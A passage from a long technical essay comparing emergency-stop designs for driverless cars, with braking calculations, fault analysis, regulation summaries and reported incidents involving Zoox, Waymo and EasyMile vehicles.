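A second computer with its own sensors is the most capable fallback. It can respond to a pedestrian who steps out after the press, and it may be able to reach the shoulder. Waymo's robotaxis already have backup computing and braking systems that can bring the car to a safe stop if the primary system fails, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, but BGR doesn't describe what the backup computer can sense. The Simplex argument weakens as the fallback becomes more capable. To cross two lanes and stop on a shoulder, a controller must recognise vehicles and predict their movements, which may make it nearly as hard to verify as the main software.

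A car that stores a stopping path doesn't need a second perception system. Each time the main software plans the next stretch of driving, perhaps ten times a second, it also plans a way to stop and sends it to a simple controller, which stores the latest one. The main software may begin a new stretch only if it has a valid stopping path for it. If it can't find one, the car follows the path already stored. So if the car sets off with a valid path stored, it should always have one. When a passenger presses the button, the controller follows that path.

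To follow the path, the controller has to track how far the car has moved and turned, which it can do with wheel-speed and rotation sensors. The errors should be small over a stop lasting a few seconds. Other traffic is a bigger problem, because the path relies on a prediction of its movements made before the button was pressed. Braking from 50 km/h at 3 m/s² takes 4.6 seconds, in which a cyclist riding at 5 m/s covers 23 metres. If the cyclist turns unexpectedly, the controller will keep following the path. Following a stored path to the shoulder takes longer than stopping in lane, so the prediction has more time to go wrong.

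A fallback that brakes in lane can also use a little information of its own to check for obstacles. A forward radar might measure the gap to the nearest object, so that the controller brakes gently by default and harder if the gap is closing too quickly. A small camera system could keep the car between its lane markings. The check can be much cruder than full perception because it only needs to detect that something is in the way. But automotive radar can confuse a stopped car with a metal sign above the road, so designers have to accept either some needless hard braking or some missed obstacles. The check also usually won't cover traffic behind or beside the car.

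### A stop that needs no working electronics

The electronics-free stop is the most surprising of the four, because it adapts to traffic even though nothing senses the traffic during the stop. *Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (Duerr, Ziehn and colleagues, 2024) describes how to plan one. The researchers, from Audi, Bosch and two German research institutes, first presented the work at a 2020 conference. They designed the stop for a car whose electronics have failed, not for a passenger button.

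The car carries a container of hydraulic fluid under pressure. While the electronics work, they send a steady "alive" signal that keeps a lock valve closed, so the pressure doesn't reach the brakes. If the signal stops, the lock valve opens and the pressure applies the brakes through a second valve, whose position determines how hard the car brakes. In the researchers' example, the electronics adjust this second valve every quarter of a second to suit the traffic. When the electronics fail, the valve stays in its last position and the car brakes at the last rate they set. A moderate force holds the steering wheel at its last angle, so the car follows an arc of known curvature.

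Their opening illustration has the same two limits as the lorry example. The car has to brake gently enough that the driver behind doesn't hit it, but hard enough that it doesn't roll into the road ahead.

To choose a rate, the planner starts with a risk map *W*(*t*, *s*), which gives a penalty for being *s* metres along the path at time *t*. The penalty is high where another vehicle will probably be, and also in places where the car shouldn't stop, such as railway tracks. For any braking rate *b* and any moment of failure *f*, the planner can calculate the car's position over the next 10 seconds and add up the penalties it would collect. Call this total *P*(*f*, *b*). The planner doesn't know when a failure will occur, so it treats every moment in the next quarter-second, *Δ*, as equally likely and picks the *b* that minimises the average:

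(1/Δ) ∫ P(f, b) df, for f from 0 to Δ

The calculation assumes that a failure will happen within that quarter-second, although one almost certainly won't. This assumption is harmless because the car uses the answer only if a failure happens. It also means the designers don't need to know how likely a failure is.

The valve takes 0.08 seconds, or 32% of the planning interval, to move from its gentlest braking setting of 1 m/s² to its hardest of 9 m/s². A failure during that time freezes it somewhere in between, so the planner includes these part-way settings in its average. Most changes are much smaller. In one example at 15 metres per second, the best choice was to increase the braking rate from 2.2 to 3.0 m/s². That change took the valve 0.008 seconds and shortened the braking distance from about 51 metres to 37.5.

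Calculating the average directly takes a lot of computation because the computer has to follow the car through every possible failure time for each candidate braking rate. Duerr and colleagues reduced this by calculating running totals of the risk along the road in advance. At each time step, the car might be anywhere within a range of positions, and the computer finds the risk in that range by subtracting the running total at its start from the total at its end. In their tests, this gave the same answers as the direct method, within numerical tolerance, in about 11% of the time. The processors they tested ranged from a desktop chip to the one in a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer. The saving is useful because equipment that the car will rarely use shouldn't take up much computing power.

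These results concern the speed and accuracy of the calculation. The researchers ran it on random risk maps and simulated traffic, and say it needs testing with more scenarios, vehicles and planning systems. Engineers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology also built the hydraulics into a Volkswagen Golf. None of this shows how many collisions the stop would prevent in real traffic.

The method has a weakness at level crossings. As the car approaches, the planner chooses harder and harder braking so that the car would stop before the tracks. Once that is no longer possible, it switches to gentle braking so that the car would clear the tracks before stopping. If the electronics fail while the valve is moving between the two settings, the car stops on the crossing. Duerr and colleagues suggest that the planner could avoid this by looking further ahead.

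A car that brakes with its steering wheel fixed can leave its lane where the road's curvature changes. If the electronics fail just as a straight road enters a bend with a radius of 100 metres, braking from 50 km/h at 6 m/s² takes 16 metres. Over that distance, the car drifts about 1.3 metres from the centre of its lane, enough to put its wheels over the line in most lanes. At 3 m/s², it travels twice as far and drifts more than 5 metres. Gentle braking gives the driver behind more time to react, but on a bend like this it can put the car into oncoming traffic.

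A passenger's button could probably trigger the same mechanism by interrupting the "alive" signal. The electronics would still be working, so the car could turn on its hazard lights and call for help. But leaving working sensors unused during the stop would be odd, so a designer might reserve the hydraulic stop for cases where a more capable fallback doesn't respond.

Brettin and colleagues object that a stop made without analysing the surroundings isn't a minimal risk manoeuvre. That only partly applies here, because the car analyses its surroundings up to a quarter of a second before the failure. After that, it can't respond to anything.

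### How much of the AI a fallback button removes

This kind of button often replaces one AI with another, though people sometimes describe it as removing the AI from the car. A second computer that can tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag almost certainly uses a trained network to do it. That network may be smaller than the main one and have a narrower job, but engineers still can't verify it the way they can verify a rule about braking.

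The other designs still rely on some decisions the main software made before the changeover. The main software planned the stored stopping path, so if it misclassified a lorry as open road, the path may run into the lorry. The electronics-free stop has a milder version of this problem. Duerr and colleagues want the emergency planner to be consistent with the regular planner and reuse its results where possible, which saves computation but means the braking rate can carry over the regular planner's mistakes.

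Braking at a fixed rate comes closest to removing the AI altogether, because how hard the car brakes doesn't depend on anything the main software computed. But that software had already set the car's speed, lane and distance from the car in front, and these largely determine whether the stop succeeds.

To find out how much of the main software the button cuts off, a designer could check which of that software's outputs can still affect the steering or brakes after someone presses it. If the fallback still uses the main software's list of detected objects, it won't help much with an object that the main software has missed.

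### Faults in the switch

The switch can fail in two ways. It may not change over when someone presses the button, which leaves the main software in control, and the passenger may not find out until it is too late. It may also change over when nobody has pressed the button, and the fallback then stops a car that was driving normally.

Engineers can make one of these faults less likely, but doing so makes the other more likely. In Duerr and colleagues' design, the stop begins when a signal disappears, so a broken wire or a failed processor also triggers it. A switch that needs a signal to change over won't react to a broken wire. The disappearing signal is better for a passenger who needs the button to work, but it produces more false stops. If each car has one false stop every 100,000 hours, a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 12 hours a day will have about one every three days, some of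 them on fast roads.

A switch that fails to change over is harder to notice, because passengers rarely press the button. If silent faults occur at a rate *λ* and the operator tests the switch at intervals of *T*, the chance that it is broken when someone needs it is roughly *λT*/2. With one silent fault every 100,000 hours, that chance is about 4% with yearly tests and about 1 in 8,000 with daily tests. The car could run this test while parked, by applying the fallback brakes and checking that the pressure rises. If the test fails during a working day, it makes sense to take the car out of service.

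The switch can also transfer only some of the controls. The fallback might control the brakes while the main software still runs the motor to hold the car at 50 km/h, or the steering might follow one controller's path and the braking another's. The switch has to transfer steering, brakes and propulsion together. The fallback should also start from the wheels' current steering angle, because a sudden jump to a new angle could throw the car out of its lane.

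### Faults that both systems share

A fallback is only useful if it still works when the main system has failed. Suppose the main system fails once in 1,000 trips and the fallback has a 1 in 1,000 chance of not working when needed. If the two faults are unrelated, both systems fail together once in a million trips. But if 5% of the main system's failures have a cause that also disables the fallback, those shared causes alone produce a double failure once in 20,000 trips, which is fifty times as often. Making the fallback more reliable would hardly change that rate, so the designers would do better to look for the shared causes.

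Electrical power is an obvious weakness that the main and fallback systems could share, and carmakers already take it into account. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) warns rescuers that cutting the low-voltage battery cables may not shut down the low-voltage system, because the car has other sources of supply. Brakes are another possible shared weakness. BGR reports that Zoox's robotaxi has several braking technologies and an independent emergency brake. Different technologies are unlikely to have the same defect, whereas two identical brakes from the same factory may well share one.

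Sensors and software are harder to separate. Spray from a lorry can cover two neighbouring cameras at once, even if they belong to different computers. Two networks trained on the same recordings may miss the same unusual vehicle. Two separate programs may also use the same map, including any mistake in it.

The main software and the fallback can also share a false assumption, which can cause a crash even when every component works as designed. If the engineers assumed that the car can always brake at 6 m/s², the main software will leave a 23-metre gap at 50 km/h. On packed snow, the car might brake at only 2 m/s² and need about 55 metres to stop, so the fallback will hit whatever is ahead. To prevent this, the car has to estimate the road's grip as it drives and slow down accordingly, which makes the fallback's guarantee depend on that estimate.

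### What Zoox's test staff reported in 2026

Accounts from Zoox employees suggest that an unplanned loss of the main system can make a car brake abruptly. Employees told TechCrunch that, as of July 2026, the company's test cars, which are modified Toyota Highlanders, were still braking too hard and injuring staff. According to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, one employee told TechCrunch that the entire system sometimes shuts down and causes extremely abrupt braking, even at high speed. BGR reports that staff call this a "nogo" event, a complete shutdown of the autonomous systems caused by an internal problem.

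Zoox replied that it takes worker injuries seriously, that hard braking is sometimes necessary, and that injuries were very few compared with the millions of miles its test fleet had driven.

These dropouts were unplanned, and no passenger pressed a button. They happened in test cars with a safety driver on board, so Zoox's purpose-built robotaxi may behave differently. The press accounts don't include the braking rate, how often the shutdowns happen, or which part of the car applies the brakes. A fallback with a single hard setting would explain abrupt braking at any speed, but other explanations are possible.

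SlashGear counts at least 24 reported injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, among both Waymo's and Zoox's test drivers. Not all of these injuries can be counted as evidence about fallbacks, because much of the braking happened when software that was still running wrongly detected something on the road. In a better-documented case of this kind, in Las Vegas in April 2024, a Zoox test car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it and a motorcycle hit it from behind, according to a recall record held by NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. The driving system itself commanded that braking, so the case shows the danger of sudden braking in traffic but is not evidence about fallbacks.

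The shutdown accounts still matter for button design because a button that triggered the same kind of stop could give whiplash to a passenger who pressed it because of smoke in the cabin, and to the people in the car behind. Duerr and colleagues' method would let a car brake gently after a shutdown if the road ahead was clear, though nobody has reported testing it in a robotaxi.

### Whether passengers have such a button today

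The public rider guides for Waymo, Tesla and Zoox don't describe a passenger button that hands the car to a separate fallback system. Other vehicles, such as low-speed shuttles or Chinese robotaxis, may have one, and operators may leave technical details out of their rider guides.

A few controls resemble this kind of button. Motional (2021), an American driverless car company, says its vehicles have a "red button" (possibly a switch or other control) as an emergency shutoff. It doesn't say whether passengers can use it or what then stops the car.

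Zoox's test Highlanders have a red button in the middle of the dashboard. In its *Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), Zoox tells police that pressing the button disengages autonomous mode and makes the car drive like an ordinary Toyota. Zoox tells them to press it only after the car is in Park. The button therefore takes control away from the main software but gives it to a human driver, so if nobody is at the wheel, nothing will stop the car.

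The door lever in Tesla's Cybercab is the closest thing to a fallback control that a passenger can reach, although Tesla doesn't disclose which system stops the car. Tesla's rider guide says passengers can pull the lever fully to stop the car in an emergency, but elsewhere says the mechanical release is only for a car that has lost power. The emergency response guide advises rescuers to keep the door open after disabling the car, because otherwise it may start driving itself again.

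## The same press under both designs, in distances and seconds

Suppose one passenger presses the stop button at 50 km/h on a city street, and another presses it at 100 km/h on a fast road. Both roads are dry, level and straight, the lane ahead is clear, and half a second passes before the brakes take effect. A fallback button makes the car brake at a constant rate in its lane. A safe-parking button makes it slow to 30 km/h, drive 300 metres to a lay-by and stop there. The numbers are round and illustrative, and some affect the result much more than others.

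### Stopping in the lane

As in the earlier lorry example, the car covers *v*²/(2*b*) metres while braking, which takes *v*/*b* seconds. The half-second delay adds 7 metres at 50 km/h, or 14 metres at 100 km/h.

| Speed | Braking rate | Braking distance | Distance from the press | Time from the press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 2 m/s² | 48 m | 55 m | 7.4 s |
| 50 km/h | 4 m/s² | 24 m | 31 m | 4.0 s |
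| 50 km/h | 8 m/s² | 12 m | 19 m | 2.2 s |
| 100 km/h | 2 m/s² | 193 m | 207 m | 14.4 s |
| 100 km/h | 4 m/s² | 96 m | 110 m | 7.4 s |
| 100 km/h | 8 m/s² | 48 m | 62 m | 4.0 s |

Braking at 2 m/s² is ordinary and gentle, while 8 m/s² is close to the most a car can manage on a dry road.

The delay matters most in a hard stop at low speed, where it accounts for more than a third of the total distance. If a designer made passengers hold the button for a second to prevent accidental stops, a car at 50 km/h would travel 14 metres in that time, which is further than its braking distance at 8 m/s².

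At 100 km/h, braking at 8 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² stops the car 48 metres shorter and about three and a half seconds sooner. The shorter distance is vital if something is standing in the road. If the emergency is inside the cabin, the passenger benefits only from the earlier stop.

### Driving to the lay-by

At 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, the car takes 36 seconds to cover the 300 metres. If it slows to that speed first and brakes to a standstill at the end, both at 2 m/s², the whole stop takes 43 seconds when the button is pressed at 50 km/h on the city street, and 50 seconds at 100 km/h on the fast road. That is about eleven times as long as a fallback stop at 4 m/s² on the city street, and about seven times as long on the fast road.

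Driving at 30 km/h is sensible on a street where the car is looking for a gap at the kerb, but less so on the fast road, where other traffic would close on it at 70 km/h. If the car has already confirmed that the lay-by is free, it can stay at 100 km/h for longer. If the stopping point is 300 metres from where the passenger pressed the button, the car could hold its speed for 107 metres, brake at 2 m/s² and stop within 18 seconds of the press. Covering the same 300 metres from 50 km/h takes 25 seconds because the car travels more slowly before it brakes.

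Crossing another lane on the way adds time. The closest official timings are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep their lane by themselves while a driver stands ready to take over. During a minimal risk manoeuvre, such a car must normally wait three seconds before changing lanes, although it may go sooner if it would otherwise miss its stopping place. At 100 km/h, it travels 83 metres in those three seconds. It should also aim not to make a driver approaching in the other lane brake harder than 3.7 m/s².

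### The gap that the driver behind needs

Suppose a driver following the driverless car at 100 km/h takes 1.5 seconds to react to its brake lights and then brakes at 6 m/s². The driver travels 41.7 metres while reacting and 64.3 metres while braking, 106 metres in total.

If the driverless car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 48 metres, so the follower needs a gap of 106 − 48 = 58 metres. Subtracting the stopping distances works here because the follower is faster than the driverless car from the moment that car brakes until both have stopped, so the gap keeps shrinking and is smallest at the end.

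If the driverless car brakes at 4 m/s², it stops in 96.5 metres. The same subtraction gives a gap of only 9.5 metres, which is wrong because the vehicles are now closest before they stop. The follower brakes harder than the car ahead, so the distance between them shrinks until both have the same speed, then grows as the follower becomes the slower of the two.

To find that smallest gap, it is easiest to work with the difference between the two speeds:

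- While the follower is reacting, the driverless car loses 4 × 1.5 = 6 m/s, and the gap shrinks by ½ × 4 × 1.5² = 4.5 metres.
- Once the follower brakes, the difference in speed falls by 6 − 4 = 2 m/s every second. It takes three seconds to disappear, and the gap shrinks by another 6²/(2 × 2) = 9 metres.

The follower needs to start at least 13.5 metres behind to avoid a collision. That gap closes while both vehicles are moving, then widens by 4 metres before they stop, so comparing only their stopping distances would give a minimum of 9.5 metres. A driver 10 metres behind would seem safe by that comparison, but would hit the driverless car 2.6 seconds after it began to brake, when it was moving at 62 km/h and the follower at 76 km/h.

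At 50 km/h, the driverless car stops before the follower has slowed to the same speed, so at both braking rates the gap needed is the follower's stopping distance minus the driverless car's. That gap is about 25 metres if the driverless car brakes at 8 m/s² and about 13 metres if it brakes at 4 m/s².

Many drivers on fast roads follow about one second behind, which is 28 metres at 100 km/h. If a driverless car ahead brakes at 4 m/s², the follower has 14 metres to spare. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the follower hits it at a speed difference of about 53 km/h. Even with a two-second gap, the follower still hits it in the harder stop, at about 18 km/h.

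The 14-metre figure assumes an alert follower with good brakes. A follower who takes 2.5 seconds to react needs a gap of 37 metres behind a car braking at 4 m/s² and 86 metres behind one braking at 8 m/s². One who reacts in 1.5 seconds but brakes at only 4 m/s² needs 42 and 90 metres respectively. Gentler braking by the driverless car reduces the gap needed in every case, but it can't make a stop in a fast lane safe for everyone behind. In a standard on remotely operated vehicles that Brettin and colleagues cite, BSI similarly considers stopping in a straight line "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

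### Traffic that arrives after the stop

Every driver who comes up behind a car stopped in its lane has to notice it in time. If the lane carries 600 vehicles an hour, one arrives every six seconds on average, and 100 arrive in ten minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that one driver in 100,000 fails to notice a stationary car in time. A car stopped for ten minutes would then have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit.

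The danger to these drivers depends on whether they can overtake. If they can't, the first few stop behind the driverless car and the rest meet the back of a queue. The queue protects the driverless car but leaves the last driver in it exposed. If they can overtake, each new arrival has to spot the stationary car and either change lanes or stop. At 100 km/h, the follower from the earlier example needs to recognise that the car is stationary from at least 106 metres away, so a stop just beyond a bend or hill crest is much more dangerous than one on a straight.

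A safe-parking car also obstructs traffic while it drives slowly to the lay-by, but far fewer vehicles catch up with it. At 600 vehicles an hour and 100 km/h, vehicles are 167 metres apart on average. Between the button press and the lay-by, the car falls about 800 metres behind where it would have been at 100 km/h, so about five vehicles catch up with it. On the 50 km/h street, two or three do.

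A car stopped in its lane meets as many vehicles in about 15 seconds on the street, or about 30 seconds on the fast road, as the other car meets while driving to the lay-by. This break-even time doesn't depend on how busy the road is, because doubling the traffic doubles both counts. The comparison slightly favours the stopped car because it ignores closing speed. Traffic closes on a stationary car at 100 km/h, compared with 70 km/h for the car driving slowly to the lay-by.

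The UN's new rules on automated driving may not produce much data on this kind of exposure. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from April, explained that the UN text didn't require manufacturers to report cases where a car reached a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place. The text also didn't define an unsafe place. A car that stopped in a fast lane could therefore count as a success.

### What hard braking does to passengers

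On 20 February 2020, a self-driving shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, stopped suddenly, and one of its two passengers slid from her seat to the floor and sought medical attention. The shuttle was travelling at 7.1 mph (about 11 km/h), according to Smart Columbus' *Putting Safety Management Plan into Practice* (2024). Nobody had pressed a stop button. EasyMile, the shuttle's French manufacturer, found that the steering had deviated slightly, which broke one of the rules the vehicle has to satisfy to keep moving. The company called the stop "the safest response" in a statement that Smart Cities Dive (2020) quoted, and said that subways and trams brake more abruptly.

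The public accounts don't give the braking rate in Columbus. *Evaluation Tools for Low-Speed Automated Vehicle (LSAV) Transit Readiness of the Area* (Hong, Klauer and colleagues, 2022) reports one for another EasyMile shuttle, an EZ10 Gen 3 studied for seven months on public roads in Fairfax County, Virginia. Its automatic emergency stops averaged 0.3 g, or about 2.9 m/s², enough to slide passengers off their seats if they weren't wearing a belt or holding on.

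If the Columbus shuttle braked at the same rate, it stopped in 1.7 metres and about a second. Its low speed did little to protect the passenger because the force on her depended on how hard the shuttle braked. Braking at that rate from a higher speed would make the force last longer, more than nine seconds from 100 km/h.

The Fairfax shuttle also had a human operator, who could start a "soft stop" at 0.05 g, a sixth of the automatic rate. Hong and colleagues report that operators learned which situations tended to trigger an emergency stop and used the soft stop first. Over the seven months, soft stops became more frequent and emergency stops appeared to become rarer. Braking this gently works for a shuttle with a top speed of 12 mph, but stopping from 50 km/h would take 28 seconds and almost 200 metres. A fallback that has to stop a car within a few seconds must brake too hard to keep every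 unbelted passenger in their seat.

NHTSA responded by suspending passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in 10 states (Insurance Journal, 2020). Input's *EasyMile's self-driving shuttles can't carry passengers until further notice* mentions a similar incident in Utah the previous July. Before the shuttles could carry passengers again, EasyMile had to fit seat belts, add signs and an audio warning about sudden stops, and give operators more training. The company also loosened its rules, within its safety limits, to trigger fewer sudden stops. Smart Columbus's list of changes doesn't include a lower braking rate. The regulator evidently accepted that the shuttles would sometimes brake this hard and focused on preparing passengers for it.

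That is a reasonable approach for a driverless taxi too, but a passenger who has unbuckled to help someone who has collapsed may press the button while out of their seat. A car that senses an open belt could brake more gently when the road ahead is clear, or warn passengers to hold on in the half-second before it brakes, though most people need longer than that to act on a warning.

### Limits on braking

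Under the United Nations regulation for cars with a driver on standby, a minimal risk manoeuvre should aim to brake no harder than 4.0 m/s². The regulation allows harder braking for very short periods, for example to get the driver's attention with a jolt, or after a severe system or vehicle failure. Any braking demand above 5.0 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre, which the regulation reserves for an imminent collision.

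A limit of 4 m/s² protects the traffic behind fairly well, since an alert driver one second back can cope with it. It protects an unbelted passenger less, because it is well above the 2.9 m/s² that could slide people off their seats in Fairfax. Under the regulation, this limit is acceptable for the driver, at least, because the system works only while the driver's belt is fastened.

Regulation 157 doesn't cover driverless taxis or mention a passenger's stop button. As a benchmark, though, it would count against a fallback that always brakes at 8 m/s², because its exception for severe failures wouldn't apply when a passenger pressed the button in a car that was working properly. The regulation also allows the cars it covers to travel above 60 km/h only if they can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. A fallback that can only brake in its lane would therefore be acceptable on the 50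 km/h street but not on the 100 km/h road.

The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The figure of 4 m/s² also appears in the accompanying global technical regulation, but its role there is different or at least less clear. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a draft amendment from May that removes the square brackets from a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s² in an annex table. Square brackets mark wording that negotiators haven't settled. The amendment also replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in that table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

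A threshold in a table isn't necessarily a limit on how hard a car may brake, and the summary doesn't describe it as one. A fixed limit would also fit poorly with the general approach of the new rules. Japan's representative explained when presenting the drafts in March that they rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). A safety case is the manufacturer's structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. Under this approach, a manufacturer would have to justify its fallback's braking rate for the roads where its cars operate, and two manufacturers could justify different rates.

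### From the press to standstill

In the timeline, the fallback brakes at 4 m/s² and the safe-parking stop brakes at 2 m/s². Each entry gives the time and distance travelled since the press.

| | Fallback, 50 km/h | Safe parking, 50 km/h | Fallback, 100 km/h | Safe parking, 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts to slow | 0.5 s, 7 m | 0.5 s, 7 m | 0.5 s, 14 m | 0.5 s, 14 m |
| Slows to 30 km/h | 1.9 s, 22 m | 3.3 s, 38 m | 5.4 s, 102 m | 10.2 s, 189 m |
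| Reaches the lay-by | – | 39 s, 338 m | – | 46 s, 489 m |
| Standstill | 4.0 s, 31 m | 43 s, 355 m | 7.4 s, 110 m | 50 s, 507 m |
| Vehicles that catch up with it in its lane within ten minutes | About 100 | 2 or 3 | About 100 | About 5 |

The fallback stops the car much sooner than safe parking at any braking rate from 2 to 8 m/s², whether the delay is half a second or one second. The distance to the parking place matters far more. Every extra 100 metres at 30 km/h adds 12 seconds, so a lay-by a kilometre away would mean a stop of about two minutes. But if there is a free space at the kerb 55 metres ahead on the city street, safe parking at 2 m/s² takes 7.4 seconds, the same as a fallback stop at that rate, and the car ends up out of the traffic.

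The danger to the driver behind depends mainly on the braking rate, not on the type of button. A fallback that brakes at 4 m/s² when the road ahead is clear avoids most of the extra risk of a hard stop. On a slippery road, neither vehicle may be able to brake at the assumed rates, and the driver behind can no longer brake harder than the car in front. If both can manage only 3 m/s² and the driverless car brakes at that rate, the driver behind needs a gap of 42 metres at 100 km/h instead of 14.

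The advantage of the lay-by depends on how long the car would otherwise stand in its lane. If the car could move off within about 15 seconds on the street, or 30 on the fast road, driving to the lay-by doesn't reduce the number of vehicles that have to deal with it. A passenger who has pressed an emergency button is unlikely to be ready to continue that soon, and a latched stop also needs someone to release it.

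## Which emergencies each design handles and which it does not

A safe-parking button relies on the main driving software, and a passenger may be pressing it because that software is failing. This is the main argument for a fallback button. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. The passenger presses the button because the driving has gone wrong.
2. Nobody should trust a system that is driving wrongly to plan its own stop.
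3. An independent system would stop the car more safely.

Conclusion: the button should take the main system out of the decisions.

Each premise is true in some emergencies and false in others, and the conclusion follows only where all three hold at once.

### Why passengers press the button

Koopman's *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle* (2022), a blog post adapted from his book on automated vehicle safety, lists reasons why someone might want to leave a moving car. Some are unrelated to the driving, such as claustrophobia, fear of another passenger and a fire in the cabin. Others involve the driving, such as the car heading into flood water. Passengers can also misjudge the driving. For example, hard braking for a cyclist they can't see feels the same as braking for nothing.

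Even if most presses have other causes, a fallback button could still be the better choice, because the rare driving failures may do much more harm. Let *q* be the share of presses in which the main system would mishandle the stop, and *b* the extra harm that safe parking does in those cases. In all the other cases the fallback does some extra harm, *a*, by leaving the car in a worse place. The fallback button does less harm overall if

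q × b > (1 − q) × a, which is the same as q > a/(a + b)

The fallback button is better once *q* passes about 9% if a mishandled pull-over is ten times as harmful as a needless stop in lane, or 50% if the two are equally harmful. The threshold is higher on a motorway, where a needless stop in lane is more dangerous. Operators could estimate *q* by asking passengers why they pressed the button, since support staff often speak to them afterwards.

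### Whether a car that drives badly can still stop well

Whether the car can stop or park safely depends on which part has failed. A car with a routing fault may repeatedly take the same wrong turning while still detecting and braking for every pedestrian. It can easily stop in its lane and can probably park. A perception fault is a much bigger threat to pulling over safely, and planning faults fall somewhere between routing and perception faults.

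Brettin and colleagues call a system "fail-degraded" if it has a fault and works less well than normal but stays in a safe state, and "fail-unsafe" if it can't stay in a safe state. The argument for the fallback button treats every driving error as fail-unsafe. A passenger in the back seat usually can't tell which kind it is, which is some reason to assume the worst.

Designers who distrust the main system have reason to consider a simpler stop before adding another computer to take control. Stopping in lane demands much less of the software than parking does, so software that is too unreliable to park may still be reliable enough to brake.

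### Whether the independent system stops more safely

A simpler fallback system avoids the main software's errors only by leaving out most of its abilities. A fallback that senses only the distance to the nearest object can't recognise a junction, a tunnel or a railway line, so it will stop even in one of those places. It works best at low speed on a straight road with space ahead, where the exact stopping place hardly matters.

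A fallback with its own cameras and laser scanners sees more, but it may share the main system's blind spots. For example, roof-mounted sensors cannot see under the car.

Even if all three premises are true of some emergency, they justify removing the main system only when it is failing, and pressing the button doesn't by itself show that it is.

### Fire, illness, flood water, level crossings and hostile crowds

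We assume that the simpler system brakes in its lane and checks for obstacles ahead, and that safe parking looks for a place to stop outside the traffic lanes.

If a fire starts in the cabin while the car is driving through a tunnel at 80 km/h, 600 metres from the exit, the car can be outside in 27 seconds, whereas a fallback stops it in about six. For a smouldering bag, the extra 21 seconds are probably worth it, because passengers who get out in the tunnel will be standing in a traffic lane with smoke collecting around them. If a battery fire is filling the cabin with smoke, 21 seconds is too long. If the exit is three kilometres away, the drive takes more than two minutes and stopping at once is clearly better, but a car designed to park only outside the lanes would keep going. The main software might also be unable to continue, since designers might program a car not to drive through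 heavy smoke, as Koopman's post mentions. Remote staff may be out of reach in a tunnel, so the design can't rely on them to decide.

A passenger who falls ill is the easiest case for safe parking, because the car can still drive safely and a stop at the kerb lets an ambulance crew work out of the traffic. A fallback stop gets the car stationary sooner, which matters if someone needs chest compressions, but if there is a free space at the kerb nearby, safe parking is nearly as quick and keeps them out of the traffic. If the patient is alone and loses consciousness after pressing the button, a latched stop in lane leaves them there until remote staff or a passer-by intervenes. For many illnesses the best response is to drive to a hospital. Neither button can do that, so the passenger also needs a way to call someone who can change the destination.

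Flood water is the emergency that most favours the fallback. Suppose the water is 40 metres ahead, the car is doing 50 km/h and the software has mistaken the water for ordinary road. A fallback braking at 4 m/s² stops in 31 metres without having to recognise the water. Safe parking at 2 m/s² needs 55 metres even if it starts braking immediately, and the software's mistake gives it no reason to brake that soon. All three premises are true here: the driving has gone wrong, the error would spoil the pull-over, and the simpler system does better. Both designs work poorly once the car is in the water, because the passenger may need it to reverse out.

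A fallback stop on a level crossing could be fatal. The main software should have the tracks on its map, and it can drive clear of them before finding a place to park. A fallback without that map may stop on the rails unless its designers have specifically prevented this. If the car has already broken down on the crossing, neither kind of stop button helps, and the passengers need to be able to open the doors and get out.

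In the last case, hostile people surround the car. They have probably already forced it to stop by standing in front of it, and the passenger wants to leave. Koopman's post discusses passengers who want to force a stopped car to move because someone is threatening them at a traffic light. A human driver can decide to set off, even at the risk of injuring an attacker, and takes responsibility for the result. A stop button doesn't give the passenger that option. A fallback button may make things worse, because a frightened passenger who presses it could lock the car in place just as a gap opens. Safe parking may move the car a few metres to the kerb, still beside the crowd. If the threat is another passenger, however, the person at risk needs a quick stop and doors that open, preferably somewhere with people around.

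### The Waymo that circled with Mike Johns aboard

In late 2024, a Waymo taking AI consultant Mike Johns to the airport in Phoenix, Arizona, repeatedly circled a car park. He said it made eight circles over five to seven minutes (Lake, 2025, *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control*). Waymo put the delay at five minutes and refunded the fare, according to ABC15's *Waymo passenger gets stuck in a roundabout on way to Sky Harbor*.

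Johns's video shows him talking to a Waymo agent through the car's speakers. He told her that he had a flight to catch and couldn't get out, and asked whether someone had hacked the car. She said it might be a "routing issue". She also said that she had no option to control the car but was trying to pull it over, and that he should use his phone app. Johns told Lake that this annoyed him, because the problem was between the agent and the car.

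It is unclear whether he pressed a stop control. Ars Technica's *I'm getting dizzy* says the video doesn't make clear whether he tapped "Pull over". The Autopian says he hadn't. Smiley, in *Going in circles*, says the button "seemingly didn't work", but she is retelling the story second-hand and doesn't establish that he pressed it.

Accounts of how the ride ended also conflict. The Autopian says the end of the video shows a remote operator stopping the car, and a repost of a CNN report, *Waymo passenger nearly misses his flight after car drives in circles*, also says that Waymo support pulled the car over remotely. Torque News, relaying CBS, reports that the agent said she couldn't make the car pull over, and the Los Angeles Times (2025) says she seemed to struggle to get it to stop. These accounts may all be true if she had no direct control but could send the car a request, or if a colleague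 eventually stopped the car. A remote command most likely ended the ride, but this isn't certain.

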